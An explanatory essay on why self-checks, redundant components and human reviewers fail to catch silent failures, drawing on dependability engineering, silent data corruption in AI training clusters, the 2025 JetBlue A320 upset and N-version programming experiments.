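# Why self-checking and redundancy cannot eliminate silent failures in systems supervised by people

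## What is a silent failure, and what is meant to catch it?

A silent failure is a wrong output or a lost function that produces no alarm or other sign that would prompt anyone to act. Such failures occur in aircraft controls, the shutdown systems of oil platforms, office software and AI models. To guard against them, engineers build components that test themselves, install extra components so that one can be checked against another or replace it, design for extremely low failure rates, and assign a person to watch the result.

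Most of the vocabulary comes from dependability engineering, which studies how far people can justifiably rely on a system. In an invented example, an agency pays a flat monthly benefit to anyone whose income averages less than 1,800 a month. Each month an automated system uses wage records to decide who qualifies. It tests its own output, the agency compares its decisions with those of a second system, and a human reviewer signs them off. One claimant earns 400 a week, which averages 1,733 a month over a year, so she qualifies. But the system adds up the wages paid in each calendar month, so when a month has five paydays, it gets 2,000 and refuses her.

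### Fault, error and failure

The standard definitions come from *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004). A failure occurs when the service a system delivers departs from correct service. In this case, the failure is the refusal that reaches the claimant. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, here the stored figure of 2,000. A fault is the cause of an error, here the line of code that adds up paydays instead of averaging them. *Fault-Tolerant Avionics* (Hitt and Mulcare, 2001) summarizes the chain as a fault causing an error, and an error causing a failure.

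A fault often doesn't lead to a failure. For claimants paid monthly, the fault stays dormant because one payday a month gives the right figure. In a month with four paydays, the weekly earner's total is 1,600, which is also wrong, but it is below the limit, so the decision is still right. A long run of correct decisions is therefore weak evidence that the program has no fault.

A program can also follow its specification to the letter and still fail. Perhaps the agency's own guidance told the programmers to add up paydays. Avižienis and colleagues would count the refusal as a failure all the same, because they measure a service against what the system is for and not against the document that describes it. People may recognise a failure of this sort only by its consequences. (Aviation documents use one of these words differently. In the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from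 the US aviation regulator, an "error" is a mistake by crew, maintenance staff or developers.)

### Silent failure and fail-silent design

Avižienis and colleagues distinguish signalled failures, where a detecting mechanism warns the user, from unsignalled failures, where the user gets no warning. Recent writers on AI systems call unsignalled failures silent failures, but Avižienis and colleagues use "silent failure" to mean that a system delivers no service at all.

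That older sense survives in the term "fail-silent", which describes a design property almost opposite to silent failure. A fail-silent component stops producing output when it detects that it is wrong. A fail-silent claims system would issue no decision on the weekly earner's claim, which would sit in a queue until a caseworker picked it up. The design works only if a person or another component is expecting the output. Otherwise, nobody notices that the output is missing, and the fail-silent component can cause a silent failure.

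Hitt and Mulcare give a common definition of reliability as the probability of a correct output, and define safety as the probability that the output is either correct or detectably wrong. A silent failure reduces both, because the output is wrong and the error isn't detectable. A detectable failure reduces only reliability, so a claims system that answered every claim with an error message would have no reliability but perfect safety.

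Whether a failure is silent depends on who is looking. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) classifies failures in conversations with AI models by the user's reaction. A failure is visible if the user corrects the model, complains or repeats the request, and invisible if the answer is wrong or inadequate but the user doesn't object, and may even thank the model. Some conversations contain both, as when a user corrects a factual mistake but doesn't notice that the model has dropped one of the requirements.

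### Four forms

In *When Errors Become Narratives*, Wu (2026) documented 22 silent failures over eight weeks in a personal-assistant system that runs on large language models, the AI models behind chatbots. Wu owned and operated the system, and no independent annotator checked the classification, so the proportion of failures in each category deserves little weight. The individual cases are still useful because Wu traced each one to its cause.

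A silent failure can be a wrong output that looks right. In one of Wu's incidents, a malformed character broke a request, and the error messages ended up in a store meant to hold news items for a language model. The model wrote a confident analysis of a nonexistent crisis at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the system sent it to the user as a routine digest. An output can also be wrong because of what it leaves out. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) classifies 170 silent failures of AI agents, programs in which a language model carries out a task in several steps. The largest class, with 82 cases, is omission, in which the agent left a security condition unaddressed. A reader who looks for mistakes in the text will not find this kind of failure.

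A function can also fail silently by not running. Wu's system included a daily analysis job that had passed its tests and was fully installed, but it never ran because someone forgot to add a line to the scheduler by hand. A job that never runs leaves no log to inspect. Standby equipment is especially prone to this kind of failure, since a shutdown valve that has seized open looks the same as a working one until it has to close. The FAA uses the term "latent failure" for a failure that nobody detects when it occurs. The corresponding term in the process industry is "dangerous undetected", which Hauge, Lundteigen and colleagues (2009), in *Reliability Prediction Method for Safety Instrumented Systems*, use for failures that only a manual test or a real emergency will reveal.

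Sometimes the alarm itself stops. Wu's watchdog, a program that raises an alert when other programs stop, stayed down for seven days because nothing monitored it. In the same system, 67 automatic checks ran empty code for months and passed every time. The main output may be correct throughout such a period, and the harm comes when something else breaks without triggering an alert.

Slow drift is the remaining form. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes the observable error as a sum of small deviations,

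$$E = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \delta_i,$$

where each $\delta_i$ is too small to trigger any alarm. Suppose the benefit agency has an alarm for any month in which the refusal rate jumps by two percentage points. A rate that creeps up by half a point a month will rise six points in a year without setting it off. The paper presents this accumulation as common to all silent failures, which seems too strong. Wu's unscheduled job had failed completely on its first day.

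### One wrong decision, layer by layer

The refused claim first goes through the system's self-check. Suppose this check tests whether the income figure is in a plausible range and whether the decision agrees with the figure. An income of 2,000 is plausible and exceeds 1,800, so the refusal passes. A check that compared the figure with last month's 1,600 and flagged the 25% increase could have stopped it.

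Engineers measure the strength of a check by its coverage, the probability that it detects a failure when one occurs. If 100 decisions are wrong and the check flags 90 of them, its coverage is 0.9. Coverage doesn't measure how often the system goes wrong or how many alarms are false. Avižienis and colleagues point out that it also holds only for a stated class of failures. The agency's check might catch nearly every garbled wage record but no five-payday refusals, and a single average would hide the difference. Hauge and colleagues state that automatic self-tests never detect all failures.

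The next check is the comparison with the second system. If that system averages income over the year, it arrives at 1,733 and approves the claim. The disagreement proves that at least one system is wrong, though not which one, and the agency can hold back the refusal. Redundancy is meant to catch errors this way, but it depends on the systems being independent, meaning that a failure of one does not make a failure of the other more likely. If both suppliers worked from the same guidance about adding up paydays, both systems refuse the claim for the same reason, which is called a common-cause failure, and their agreement looks like confirmation.

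Hauge and colleagues tie this risk to the origin of a failure. They treat wear in individual parts as independent, while mistakes in specification, design or operation can, as a general rule, disable several components at once. The FAA requires the manufacturer to show that failures are independent, and it counts any set of failures not shown to be independent as a single failure. The evidence on AI models is mixed. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) reports that, of the programming tasks on which at least one of GPT-5 and Llama 4 failed silently, both did so on about half. But on 16 tasks only one of the study's four models failed silently, and there a comparison of the models' answers might have revealed the failure.

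A wrong refusal that passes both automatic layers is an escaped failure. It reaches the human reviewer unmarked, with the figure of 2,000 and a note that the two systems agree. She can still stop it by opening the wage records and counting the paydays, but if she only confirms that 2,000 is more than 1,800, she repeats the self-check. She needs ground truth, meaning the correct answer established independently of the system she is checking. Here that is the average she works out herself from the wage records and the benefit rules.

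A person reading the output caught roughly 70 per cent of the failures that Wu documented, while the system's 4,286 unit tests and 827 governance checks mostly showed no problem. That share somewhat overstates how much people catch, because the collection excludes failures that the tests caught early and those that nobody has noticed yet. In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, a perspective paper without new data, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) warn that oversight can exist in name only where reviewers lack the time, evidence or authority to question a recommendation. If the reviewer misses a failure, only the claimant can still object, and by then she has already lost a month's money.

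### How to read a failure probability

For functions in continuous use, engineers give a probability of failure per hour. The FAA calculates this as a fleet average, dividing the number of times a failure condition is expected to occur over the operating life of all airplanes of a type by the total hours they will fly. The maximum it allows falls as the effects become more severe, from about one in a thousand per flight hour for minor effects to one in a billion (10⁻⁹) for catastrophic ones. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the last figure comes from dividing a target of less than one accident in ten million hours, for all systems together, among the roughly 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident on a large aircraft. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year would have one event from a given condition roughly every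 330 years, and one from all 100 conditions together every three or four years.

A function that operates only when needed has a probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that it will not work when it is needed. This probability depends heavily on how long a failure can stay hidden. If a shutdown valve fails silently about once in 100,000 hours and engineers test it once a year, a failure goes undiscovered for half a year on average, or 4,380 hours, because it can happen at any point between tests. The valve is therefore broken without anyone knowing for about 4.4 per cent of the time, and it will fail to work in about four emergencies in a hundred. Monthly tests would reduce the figure to below 0.4 per cent, although the valve would fail just as often. These figures assume that the test finds every failure, but Hauge and colleagues mention valves that close in a routine test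 and then fail to close against the pressure of a real emergency.

In the benefit agency, every claim is a demand. At 50,000 claims a month, even a rate of one wrong decision in 1,000 affects 50 people a month.

### Why a loud failure is usually cheaper

If the program had crashed on the fifth payday instead of adding it in, staff would have noticed the same morning and decided the claim by hand while a programmer looked for the cause. The harm would have been a delay. Because the error is silent, the program instead refuses everyone in the same position in every month with five paydays. With 200 such claimants and four such months a year, one line of code produces 800 wrong refusals annually.

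Coding agents repeat their failures in this way too, as conventional software does. In *Confident and Wrong*, agents attempted each task five times, and where they failed silently the wrong fixes were nearly identical from run to run, so running an agent again mostly reproduced the mistake. Silent failures can also go unnoticed for a long time, from 13 hours to 60 days in Wu's incidents (the longest case was a failing backup). Wu estimates that finding a silent failure took ten to a hundred times as long as repairing it.

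Loud failures also cause problems. Hauge and colleagues note that when a safety system on an oil platform shuts down production for no reason, the operator loses output, may have to burn off gas, and faces the hazards of a restart. Some functions cannot stop safely. According to Hitt and Mulcare, electronic primary flight controls on a civil aircraft typically have to keep working after two failures. A loud failure is therefore an advantage only when the system can stop safely. A benefit agency normally can, though a late payment is hard on someone with rent due.

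The agency therefore has good reason to add layers that turn silent failures into loud ones. The self-check removes some wrong decisions, the second system removes more, and the reviewer catches some of the rest, but others get past all three.

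## How does a component check itself, and what does the check miss?

A self-check compares a component's result with other information, such as a second copy of the result, a few extra digits stored beside it, a deadline or a range of sensible values. It can reject only results that contradict this information, which is why the benefit agency's self-check let the wrong refusal through.

### The main self-checks

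Hitt and Mulcare list seven classes of check for aircraft electronics: coding, replication, timing, reasonableness, diagnostic, reversal and structural checks. The simplest coding check is parity. When a computer stores a number in binary, it adds one bit to make the total number of ones even. If a bit later flips, the total becomes odd, and the computer detects the error when it next reads the number. The weekly earner's correct average income, 1,733, is 11011000101 in binary. That has six ones, so the parity bit is 0. A flip in the third digit would change the income to 1,989 and, if undetected, lead to a refusal. The check would catch it because there would be seven ones. If one of the original ones flipped to zero at the same time, the total would be even again and the wrong number would pass.

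Error-correcting codes use several parity bits, each covering a different, overlapping group of bits. A single flip changes the parity of a particular combination of groups, which identifies the flipped bit so the memory can flip it back. A common version adds 8 parity bits to every 64 bits of data, corrects any single flip and detects any two. Three flips can produce the same pattern as one, in which case the memory changes a fourth, correct bit and logs a successful correction.

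These codes protect a number while a computer stores or transmits it, but they can't detect that the number was wrong to begin with. If the processor calculates 2,000 instead of 1,733, the memory derives the check bits from 2,000, and they will match it from then on.

To check the calculation itself, engineers can run it on two units and compare the outputs, which is called duplicate-and-compare. If the outputs differ, the comparator blocks both, which makes the pair fail-silent. With three or more units, a majority vote can let the system keep producing output. Hitt and Mulcare describe two standards of agreement. Some designs require the outputs to match bit for bit, which works only if both units receive identical inputs. Others accept any difference below a threshold, so they miss errors smaller than the threshold.

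A reversal check works backwards from the output to the input, for instance by squaring a square root. A structural check tests the form of the data, such as whether a file that should hold 500 claims does.

Most timing checks use a watchdog timer, a counter that runs down independently of the main program and restarts the computer if it reaches zero. The program has to reset the counter at regular intervals. If it crashes or gets stuck in a loop, the resets stop and the computer restarts. But a program that produces wrong results on schedule will keep resetting the timer. So will a program whose main task has stopped while the routine that sends the resets is still running, which is why careful designers have the program send a reset only after every task has reported progress.

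Reasonableness checks, or plausibility limits, reject values that are too high, too low or changing too fast. The limits are hard to set. A limit on monthly increases tight enough to catch the five-payday error would also flag everyone who had worked overtime. Limits can also fail on a pattern that the designers didn't foresee. *Single Event Upset*, an account by Belgium's solar research centre (SIDC), summarizes the Australian investigation of a Qantas flight in October 2008. One of three units that supply an Airbus A330 with air and motion data sent out false spikes in the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. A gap in how the flight control software handled such data let through two spikes about 1.2 seconds apart. The computers reacted as if the aircraft were stalling and pushed the nose down, injuring more than 100 people.

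Diagnostic checks, usually called built-in tests, feed a component known inputs and compare the results with stored answers, as a personal computer does when it powers on. McWilliam, Khan and colleagues point out in *Zero-Maintenance of Electronic Systems* that some faults cause no immediate error and can lie dormant indefinitely, and that a test finds these only if it exercises the faulty part in the right way. Transient faults are even harder for these tests to detect, because a fault that lasts a millisecond has usually gone by the time a test runs. Hitt and Mulcare cite several studies in which permanent faults caused only a small fraction of all detected errors. Maintenance staff use the term "no fault found" when a unit malfunctions in service and then passes every test on the bench.

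### Who checks the checker?

A comparator that reports on a single wire, with 0 for agreement and 1 for disagreement, will always report agreement if the wire sticks at 0. A second comparator added to check the first would have the same weakness.

Carter and Schneider (1968), in *Design of Dynamically Checked Computers*, gave the checker two output wires. The wires carry opposite values (01 or 10) when everything is working and equal values (00 or 11) when something is wrong. Both wires keep changing in normal operation, so a wire that sticks at one value eventually produces an equal pair, which triggers an alarm.

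Anderson and Metze (1973), in *Design of Totally Self-Checking Check Circuits for m-Out-of-n Codes*, set out exactly what such a circuit has to do. Their definitions depend on a list $F$ of assumed faults and on a code, the set of patterns that count as valid. Let $z(x)$ be the correct output for input $x$, and $z(x,f)$ the output when fault $f$ is present. A circuit is fault-secure if no assumed fault can produce an output that is wrong but valid:

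$$\text{for every } f \in F \text{ and every valid } x:\quad z(x,f)=z(x)\ \text{ or }\ z(x,f)\text{ is invalid.}$$

It is self-testing if every assumed fault reveals itself for at least one valid input:

$$\text{for every } f \in F \text{ there is a valid } x \text{ such that } z(x,f) \text{ is invalid.}$$

A totally self-checking circuit is both fault-secure and self-testing. If it were only fault-secure, a fault could go undetected until a second one occurred, and the two together might produce a wrong but valid output. A circuit that is only self-testing could deliver wrong results until it received an input that revealed the fault.

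The two-rail checker is the standard example. Suppose that two duplicate units each produce two digits, and that the designer inverts the digits of one unit. The checker then receives $a_1, a_2$ from one unit and $b_1, b_2$ from the other, and each $b$ should be the opposite of its $a$. The checker computes

$$f = a_1a_2 + b_1b_2, \qquad g = a_1b_2 + b_1a_2,$$

where a product means "and" and a plus sign means "or". If the digits are $a = (1,1)$ and $b = (0,0)$, then $f=1$ and $g=0$, a valid pair. If a fault changes $b_1$ to 1, then $f=1$ and $g=1$, and the equal pair signals an error. For longer words, designers combine these cells in a tree until a single pair of wires is left.

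The same circuit also exposes its own faults. It contains four "and" gates, and each of the four valid input patterns switches on exactly one of them. If a gate sticks at 0, the pattern that should switch it on produces 00. If it sticks at 1, other patterns produce 11. Ordinary traffic therefore tests the checker all the time, without a second circuit to check it.

This holds for the faults on the list, which for a two-rail checker are normally single wires or gates stuck at 0 or 1. It also assumes that all four patterns turn up before a second fault occurs. If one of the digits is a warning flag that is almost never on, half the patterns hardly ever appear, and a stuck gate can stay hidden for years. An electrical disturbance that hits several gates at once isn't on the list. Some device also has to read the last pair of wires and stop the machine. The chain of checks ends with that device,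 which is small enough for engineers to test separately but can still fail.

### Why coverage stays below 1

Coverage falls short of 1 partly because some real faults aren't on the assumed list. Hitt and Mulcare say that building a system to tolerate every possible fault is generally not economical, so designers have to choose which faults to cover based on each one's likelihood and effects. Physical breakdowns are fairly easy to list in advance, but design mistakes, which Hitt and Mulcare call unpredictable, are not.

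The checker can also be broken. Totally self-checking circuits can detect faults in their own checkers, provided the faults are of the kinds the designers assumed, but most checks in ordinary software have no such protection. The 67 empty checks in Wu's assistant system had a coverage of zero, though an estimate based on the design would have been much higher.

A check also misses mistakes that it shares with the function it tests. If guidance wrongly says to add up paydays, a programmer who uses it to write a test for the agency's system will write a test that expects 2,000. Building the check more carefully doesn't help, because the check correctly follows the same wrong specification.

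Even with a sound specification and a working checker, a faulty component can produce a value that a healthy one might have produced. Suppose a fault replaces an income with a random whole number between 0 and 65,535, the range that 16 bits can hold. A plausibility limit of 10,000 would miss about 15 per cent of these errors. If the fault only flips one of the lowest bits, the income changes by a few units and the limit catches nothing. A check that doesn't recompute the answer can't tell which of the plausible values is correct.

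### What imperfect coverage does to spares

Small gaps in coverage matter most in systems with standby spares, because a spare takes over only after a check detects that the active unit has failed. *Reliability Modeling Techniques for Self-Repairing Computer Systems* (Bouricius, Carter and Schneider, 1969) made coverage a parameter of reliability models.

Let each unit fail during a mission with probability $q$, and let the check have coverage $c$. The system fails if the active unit fails and then either the check misses the failure or the check detects it and the remaining units fail too. With $n$ spares the probability is

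$$P_n = q\,[(1-c) + c\,P_{n-1}], \qquad P_0 = q.$$

For $q = 0.01$ and $c = 0.99$, one spare gives $0.01 \times (0.01 + 0.99 \times 0.01) = 0.000199$. More spares reduce only the second term in the brackets, so the result never falls below $q(1-c) = 0.0001$.

| Number of spares | System failures per million missions, perfect coverage | Coverage 0.999 | Coverage 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
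| 1 | 100 | 110 | 199 |
| 2 | 1 | 11 | 102 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 10 | 101 |

At a coverage of 0.99, the first spare cuts failures by a factor of about 50, the second halves what is left, and the third does almost nothing. Once a system has two spares, improving the check helps far more than adding a third. Raising coverage to 0.999 with two spares reduces failures from 102 to 11 per million.

Adding spares also raises the share of remaining system failures that are silent. With one spare and a coverage of 0.99, about half are silent, and in the other half the check works but no units are left. With two spares, about 99 per cent are silent. The model also relies on the optimistic assumptions that units fail independently, spares never fail while waiting and switching always works.

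### How fault injection estimates coverage

Since real failures are rare, engineers usually estimate coverage by causing failures on purpose, a method called fault injection. They flip bits in a running program, force a signal to a fixed value or put a chip in a particle beam, and count how many of the resulting failures the check detects.

Suppose the check detects 990 of 1,000 injected failures. The estimated share of missed failures is 1 per cent, but with a sample of that size the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.8 per cent. In the spares example, this would put the floor between 50 and 180 failures per million missions, though injecting more failures would narrow the range.

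More injections of the same kind don't help, however, if the injected faults differ from the ones that occur in service. Overall coverage is a weighted average,

$$C = \sum_i p_i C_i,$$

where $C_i$ is the coverage for faults of type $i$ and $p_i$ is the share of that type among real faults. An experiment measures the $C_i$. The experimenter supplies the $p_i$ by choosing what to inject, often without saying so.

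*TrainSDC* (2026) tests a detector for hardware errors in AI training on two small language models, Llama 3.2-1B and Qwen3-0.6B. One part of the detector repeats some of the model's calculations, and the other looks for abnormal growth in the numbers that pass through the model. The experimenters corrupted 10, 1,000 or 100,000 numbers at a time, making 403 injections of each size for each model. On Llama, the detector caught 43 per cent of the smallest corruptions, 84 per cent of the middle ones and 86 per cent of the largest. On Qwen, it caught 41, 69 and 78 per cent.

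For Llama, the detector caught an average of 71 per cent of the injected corruptions, but this average depends on each size making up a third of the injections. If nine out of ten real corruptions were of the smallest size, with the rest split evenly between the other two sizes, the same detector would catch about 48 per cent. Small corruptions may also do less damage, so a low figure may not be as bad as it looks. Detection also depends on location, and the detector caught every direct corruption of the calculations it repeats. It raised only one false alarm in 1,628 fault-free training steps.

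*Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) injects faults into the matrix-multiplication instructions of graphics processors (GPUs) and compares how sensitive training is to bit flips in different positions, routines and stages. It proposes a lightweight check for harmful updates to the model. When the check detects one, the system repeats the latest training step. This is a good remedy for a temporary fault, but if the chip is permanently defective, the repeated step may go wrong in the same way.

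Researchers can avoid having to choose faults by using hardware that is already faulty. Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, compared training on healthy machines with training on machines that a cloud provider had withdrawn because they miscalculated. The defects are real, but the sample is biased because the provider's automated fleet management had already found every one. *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption with Different Training Characteristics* also uses real defective hardware, to test a plausibility limit on gradients, the numbers that determine how training adjusts the model. A well-chosen limit reduced the damage, but it didn't prevent failures in which the calculation produced no valid number, and it could make training worse on healthy machines.

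### Processors that miscalculate

Silent data corruption occurs when a processor computes a wrong result and raises no alarm. Engineers had long known that radiation could flip bits in memory, but two papers from 2021 persuaded many of them that processors were also a problem. In *Cores That Don't Count*, Hochschild, Turner, Mogul and colleagues at Google reported a few defective cores (the separate computing units on a chip) per several thousand machines. One core encrypted data wrongly and made a matching error when decrypting it. A check that decrypted the data on the same core would therefore have passed, although decrypting it on any other machine produced gibberish.

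*Silent Data Corruptions at Scale*, by Dixit, Pendharkar, Beadon and colleagues, traces some missing files at Facebook, now Meta, to a single processor core. The core calculated the whole-number part of 1.1 to the power of 53 as 0 instead of 156. The software used the result as a file size, so it treated the file as empty and skipped it.

Meta (2025) puts the rate at about one fault per thousand devices, compared with one per million for the bit flips that engineers used to worry about. It attributes the increase to denser chips. It gives no time period, so the figure is best read as a rough share of defective devices. At that rate, a cluster of 16,000 devices would contain about 16 defective ones.

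The research notes *Silent data corruption* also record incidents during AI training, with six in 54 days when Meta trained a model on about 16,000 GPUs and one "every week or two" at Google. Meta's figure equals one incident per 3.5 million GPU-hours, which is very rare for any one chip, but the cluster averaged one every nine days. Both companies could count only the incidents they detected. According to the notes, Google didn't explain its detection method or say whether it would catch errors in the less significant digits.

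Meta looks for defective chips in three ways. A program called Fleetscanner tests machines during maintenance and takes 45 to 60 days to cover the fleet. Ripple runs tests lasting from milliseconds to seconds alongside normal work, and covers the fleet in days. Hardware Sentinel looks for application errors that cluster on particular cores, without running any tests, and Meta says it outperforms the testing methods by 41 per cent. It can detect corruption only if it causes a visible error in an application, so it could miss a core that only produced slightly wrong numbers.

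Tests can miss these defects because whether a chip miscalculates can depend on the data, the voltage, the temperature and the chip's age, and no test can cover every combination. In *SDCs in the Wild*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 23 defective GPUs from clusters at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. In their experience, the usual synthetic tests, which run the chip hard on artificial calculations, missed more than 60 per cent of the defective devices. Only a quarter of the defects were found in testing before deployment, and 40 per cent appeared around a year after it. Some chips gave a wrong result every time the engineers repeated the workload that had exposed them, while the lowest rate was one in 100 million repetitions.

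Error-correcting codes protected the memory in these clusters, but the errors arose in the circuits that calculate, which the codes don't cover. Zheng and colleagues say the protected memory was not the source of the corruption.

During training, a corruption can happen to cause a visible failure. Zheng and colleagues describe a chip that miscounted items while the software was reserving memory, so the program crashed later, at a correct line of code. Meta describes a wrong value that turns into "not a number", a marker for an undefined result, and spreads until the whole cluster stops. But if a corrupted gradient stays within normal bounds, the other machines use it as if it were correct. Training appears to make progress while the model fails to improve, and Meta says the effects can take weeks or months to show.

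After a silent failure, engineers tend to suspect their own code. Engineers at ByteDance once ran the same training job ten times from the same starting point. The first two runs showed a sudden jump in the model's error, the next two were normal, and later jumps came at different steps. A programming mistake would normally have caused the jump at the same step each time.

ByteDance's system, SDCHunter, uses a form of duplicate-and-compare. It divides the cluster into two halves, gives both the same data and compares short fingerprints of their intermediate results. If the fingerprints differ, it repeats the step on a healthy group of machines and traces the difference to a single GPU. This works only if healthy machines produce results that are identical down to the last bit, so the engineers first removed every source of randomness from training, without measurably slowing it. The comparison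 adds about 3 per cent to the running time. Zheng and colleagues report that the system has dealt with 40 incidents and cut diagnosis time from days to less than an hour.

That is strong evidence that a well-designed check can find defects that standard tests miss. It is weaker evidence of how many defects remain, because SDCHunter runs only after something has looked wrong. Of the 23 GPUs, 13 were noticed because a training job crashed or behaved oddly, and the other 10 because they failed tests that used real workloads. A GPU that had made a model slightly worse without anyone noticing would not be in the sample. Meta describes a method that needs no such trigger, in which spare machines repeat randomly chosen training steps and a mismatch halts the job. It requires large changes to the training software and much extra hardware.

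### The JetBlue A320 upset of October 2025

Corrupted data may also have caused an incident on an Airbus A320. On 30 October 2025, JetBlue flight 1230 was cruising from Cancún to Newark at 35,000 feet in smooth air when its nose pitched down without any command from the pilots. The aircraft lost about 100 feet and 22 of the 124 people on board had minor injuries, according to the preliminary report of the NTSB, the US accident investigator, as reproduced by the independent site NTSB Reports (2025). The crew diverted to Tampa. BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, a short notice from the French investigation authority, reports that the movement lasted four to five seconds before the autopilot corrected it.

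According to the BEA notice, the pitch-down probably happened while control was switching from one elevator aileron computer (ELAC) to another. These computers move the surfaces that pitch and roll the aircraft. AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025* quotes JetBlue's service report, which records a pitch fault message for ELAC 2 and identifies that computer as the cause. So the aircraft did raise an alarm at some point, but the service report doesn't record whether it came before or after the movement. In four or five seconds, a warning would have been of little use to anyone standing in the cabin.

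Regulators acted on 28 November. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which updates the European regulator's original emergency order, requires airlines to replace ELACs that carry software version L104 with ones that carry L103+ or with another approved unit. It calls an ELAC malfunction a "possible contributing factor" and says that in the worst case the elevator could move far enough to overload the aircraft's structure. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) estimates that about 550 of the 2,007 US-registered aircraft it covers might need the change. ch-aviation's *Airlines scramble to fix A320 flight controls issue* (2025) puts the worldwide number at around 6,000.

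The source of the bad data is much less certain. Airbus (2025) announced that "intense solar radiation may corrupt data critical to the functioning of flight controls", and its alert to airlines, which AeroInside quotes, refers to solar flares. Neither the EASA nor the FAA directive mentions radiation. In its preliminary report, the NTSB says only that Airbus had identified a concern with the design of the ELAC software.

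SIDC accepts that a particle probably flipped a bit, but doubts that it came from the Sun. No solar proton event, the kind of eruption that sends high-energy particles towards Earth, was in progress on 30 October, so SIDC considers a cosmic ray from outside the solar system more likely. It also reports that Airbus tested explanations on a simulator built with real aircraft parts and ruled out all of them except a particle strike. The strength of that evidence depends on how completely Airbus's tests covered the possible causes.

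AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent* reports another explanation. The passengers allege that JetBlue knew of a recurring, fleet-wide autopilot fault when control passed from one ELAC to another. Their lawyers point out that the French notice mentions the switchover but not radiation. However, the notice is only two sentences long, and the two explanations could both be true, since a flipped bit could have caused the fault that led to the switchover.

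A much stronger burst of solar particles reached Earth on 11 November, before airlines had replaced the software. In *When the Sun disrupts aviation* (2025), the European Space Agency's space weather coordinator says that some experts rate it the most significant in almost 20 years, and that she knew of no major effects on aviation. This suggests that radiation alone very rarely triggers the fault. Radiation remains a possible cause, because a single flip would have to affect a particular piece of data at a particular moment to trigger it.

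The remedy suggests that the software was at fault, whatever corrupted the data. ch-aviation reports that the fix on newer aircraft was essentially to undo a recent update, while some older ones needed new hardware. The earlier software, L103+, does nothing to keep particles out of the computer, so if a flipped bit did start the event, L103+ must be better at stopping such a flip from reaching the elevator.

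## Why do redundant systems fail together?

How much engineers gain by adding a second or third component depends mainly on how often the components go wrong on the same input.

### The arithmetic of voting

Suppose three computers calculate the same output and a voter passes on the majority result. Each computer fails with probability $p$, independently of the others. The chance that a given two fail while the third works is $p^2(1-p)$, and there are three such pairs. All three fail with probability $p^3$. The voted system therefore fails with probability

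$$3p^2(1-p) + p^3 = 3p^2 - 2p^3.$$

For $p = 0.001$ this is about 0.000003, so voting cuts failures by a factor of more than 300. The factor grows as the computers improve, because $p^2$ shrinks faster than $p$. At $p = 0.5$ voting makes no difference, and above that it makes failure more likely. The formula assumes that the voter never fails. It also treats all double failures alike, although when two computers give different wrong answers there is no majority, and the voter can raise an alarm.

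In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli apply the formula to a program that runs once a second and fails on one run in a million. A single copy would fail about once every 12 days. Three independent versions with a voter would fail about once every 10,000 years. If the versions aren't independent, the combined system's failure rate could be anywhere from zero to about one failure per 100 hours, and no practical amount of testing can show that it is as low as the formula predicts.

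### Shared causes in hardware

For physical faults such as wear, Butler and Finelli consider it reasonable to assume that components fail independently if they have separate housings and power supplies, and are electrically isolated and well shielded. But Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, say that complete independence rarely if ever occurs in practice, even in hardware. Two valves may carry the same contaminated fluid, or the same technician may reassemble both wrongly.

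Engineers commonly allow for this with the beta-factor model. It assumes that a fraction $\beta$ of each component's failures come from a cause that disables all the redundant components at once, and that the rest are independent. If one component is out of action with probability $q$, the probability that both components of a pair are out of action is roughly

$$[(1-\beta)q]^2 + \beta q.$$

The shutdown valve that fails silently once in 100,000 hours shows how much the second term matters. Here $\beta$ is 0.1, towards the high end of the values engineers usually assume.

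| Testing | One valve failed | Both failed, if independent | Both failed, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 4.4% | 0.19% | 0.60% |
| Monthly | 0.37% | 0.0013% | 0.038% |

With yearly tests, the shared causes make the pair about three times worse than independence predicts. With monthly tests, they make it almost 30 times worse, because few independent failures are left but the shared ones remain. A pair can be at most about $1/\beta$ (ten) times better than a single valve, however reliable the valves become. Adding a third valve on the yearly schedule would only reduce the figure from 0.60 to 0.45 per cent.

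The model assumes that a shared cause always disables every component, which is too pessimistic for large groups. Estimating $\beta$ is also difficult because common-cause failures are rare at any one site, so engineers rely partly on judgement about how well the components are separated.

### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

Separation does much less against design errors. Two copies of a program contain the same faults, and if both receive an input that triggers one, both fail. (Copies can still help when a failure depends on the state of the computer as well as on the input. According to Littlewood and colleagues, Tandem computers, which ran two copies of their software slightly out of step, survived 82 per cent of software-caused failures.)

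The obvious remedy is to have separate teams write separate programs, a method called N-version programming. The Airbus A310 uses two programs to control its slats and flaps, and disconnects the system if their outputs differ by more than a threshold for too long. Swedish State Railways also used two programs around Gothenburg, and the signals turned red when the programs disagreed. In both designs, a disagreement causes a safe failure that people can notice.

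Early advocates of multi-version programming assumed that separately written programs would fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this in the 1980s in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students wrote 27 programs from one specification, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California at Irvine, with instructions not to discuss the work. Each program read simulated radar echoes and produced 241 yes-or-no results in deciding whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. To be accepted, each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, because a shared set would have removed the same faults from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program that had already been through several million tests.

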